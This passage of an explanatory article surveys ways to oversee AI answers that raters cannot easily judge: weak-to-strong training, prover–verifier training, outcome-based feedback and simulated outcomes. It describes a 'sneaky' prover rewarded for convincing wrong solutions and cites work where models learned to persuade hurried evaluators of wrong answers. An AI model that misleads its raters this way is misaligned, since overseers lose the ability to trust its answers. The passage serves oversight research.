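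However, the student had only 4 billion parameters, and the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked for scoring against correct labels. A developer whose raters can't judge the answers has no such labels. When the researchers tried one of the agents' other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking.

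### Training answers to be easier to check

Prover–verifier training is meant to make a model's answers easier to judge. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment on school mathematics with three models. The honest prover earns reward for right solutions that convince a small verifier, and the sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Unlike in a debate, the provers never reply to each other, and the verifier sees one solution without being told which prover wrote it.

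The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over successive rounds of training, people judged the solutions more accurately and quickly. When the researchers instead trained a prover only to be correct, people's accuracy fell. The improvement is encouraging because no people took part in the training, yet making solutions clear to the small verifier also made them clearer to human readers.

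The result differs from that of Wen, Zhong and colleagues, whose models learned to convince hurried evaluators of wrong answers. This is probably because the honest prover gets no reward for a wrong solution, however convincing, and the verifier is trained on solutions designed to fool it. Both the reward and the verifier's training depend on known right answers, so developers can't use the method to train on tasks that nobody can judge. They would have to train on checkable problems and hope that clear writing carries over to other tasks.

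The honest prover wrote clear solutions, but Leike says it solved far fewer problems than the model could have solved with ordinary training. He blames the requirement that the model work out the problem in the same text that the verifier checks. Letting it think first and write a clear solution afterwards might help, but the team hadn't tried this.

The experiment provides little evidence about answers beyond the rater's knowledge. Most adults could check school mathematics if they had more than 45 seconds, so clearer writing mainly saved them time.

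### Feedback after the outcome

A rater who judges advice as soon as it is given has to predict whether it will work. In the cherry-blossom example, a list of festivals looks helpful to someone at a desk, but not to a traveller who arrives in mid-May and finds the blossom is over. A traveller who rates the answer after the trip can judge what happened instead of how helpful the answer looked.

Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose good advice succeeds 70% of the time and poor advice 50%, independently. If a developer compares one result of each, the good advice does better in 35% of comparisons, the poor advice in 15%, and the rest are ties. The poor advice therefore wins 30% of the comparisons that aren't ties. These errors are random, so more feedback averages them out.

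Other errors don't average out, because people often can't tell what caused an outcome or never notice the harm. A program with the `startswith` flaw may run for years without trouble, and every user will rate it highly until someone finds the flaw.

Waiting for real outcomes is also slow and sometimes dangerous. Leike says he wouldn't want to find out whether an AI agent's long series of actions harmed anyone by running the actions to see what happens. The *RLHS* approach avoids the wait by showing raters a simulated outcome. If the simulation is accurate, raters are less influenced by how good an answer sounds, because they also see what following it would lead to.

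The simulator needs correct information, though. If the same model recommends the festivals and simulates the trip, and it wrongly places the festivals in May, the simulated traveller will enjoy the blossom. The rater will then approve bad advice more confidently than without the simulation. Comparing simulations with real outcomes would reveal such errors, but only for tasks whose outcomes arrive soon enough.

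### Tasks that still need a person's judgement

Human judgement is hardest to replace when a plan's consequences are distant. For the 30-year flood-defence plan, a rubric can list only the dangers its writers foresaw. Engineers can test parts of the plan in simulations, but they have to choose which futures to simulate. Weak-to-strong training might produce a better plan than the raters could judge, but the developer couldn't tell whether it had without correct labels or an outcome to check against.

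Research is similar when its value goes beyond a provable result. Leike says that deciding what counts as good alignment research is itself a difficult problem without correct labels. Experiments can test some of the claims in such research, but they don't show which questions deserved the effort or whether the experiments measured the right thing.

Other tasks need a person because people disagree about the standard, as the psychiatrists did about explicit AI reminders. An AI grader could apply either psychiatrist's rule consistently, and patient outcomes might help show which rule does more good. But if one rule made patients more cautious and the other made them more willing to seek help, someone would still have to decide how to weigh those effects.
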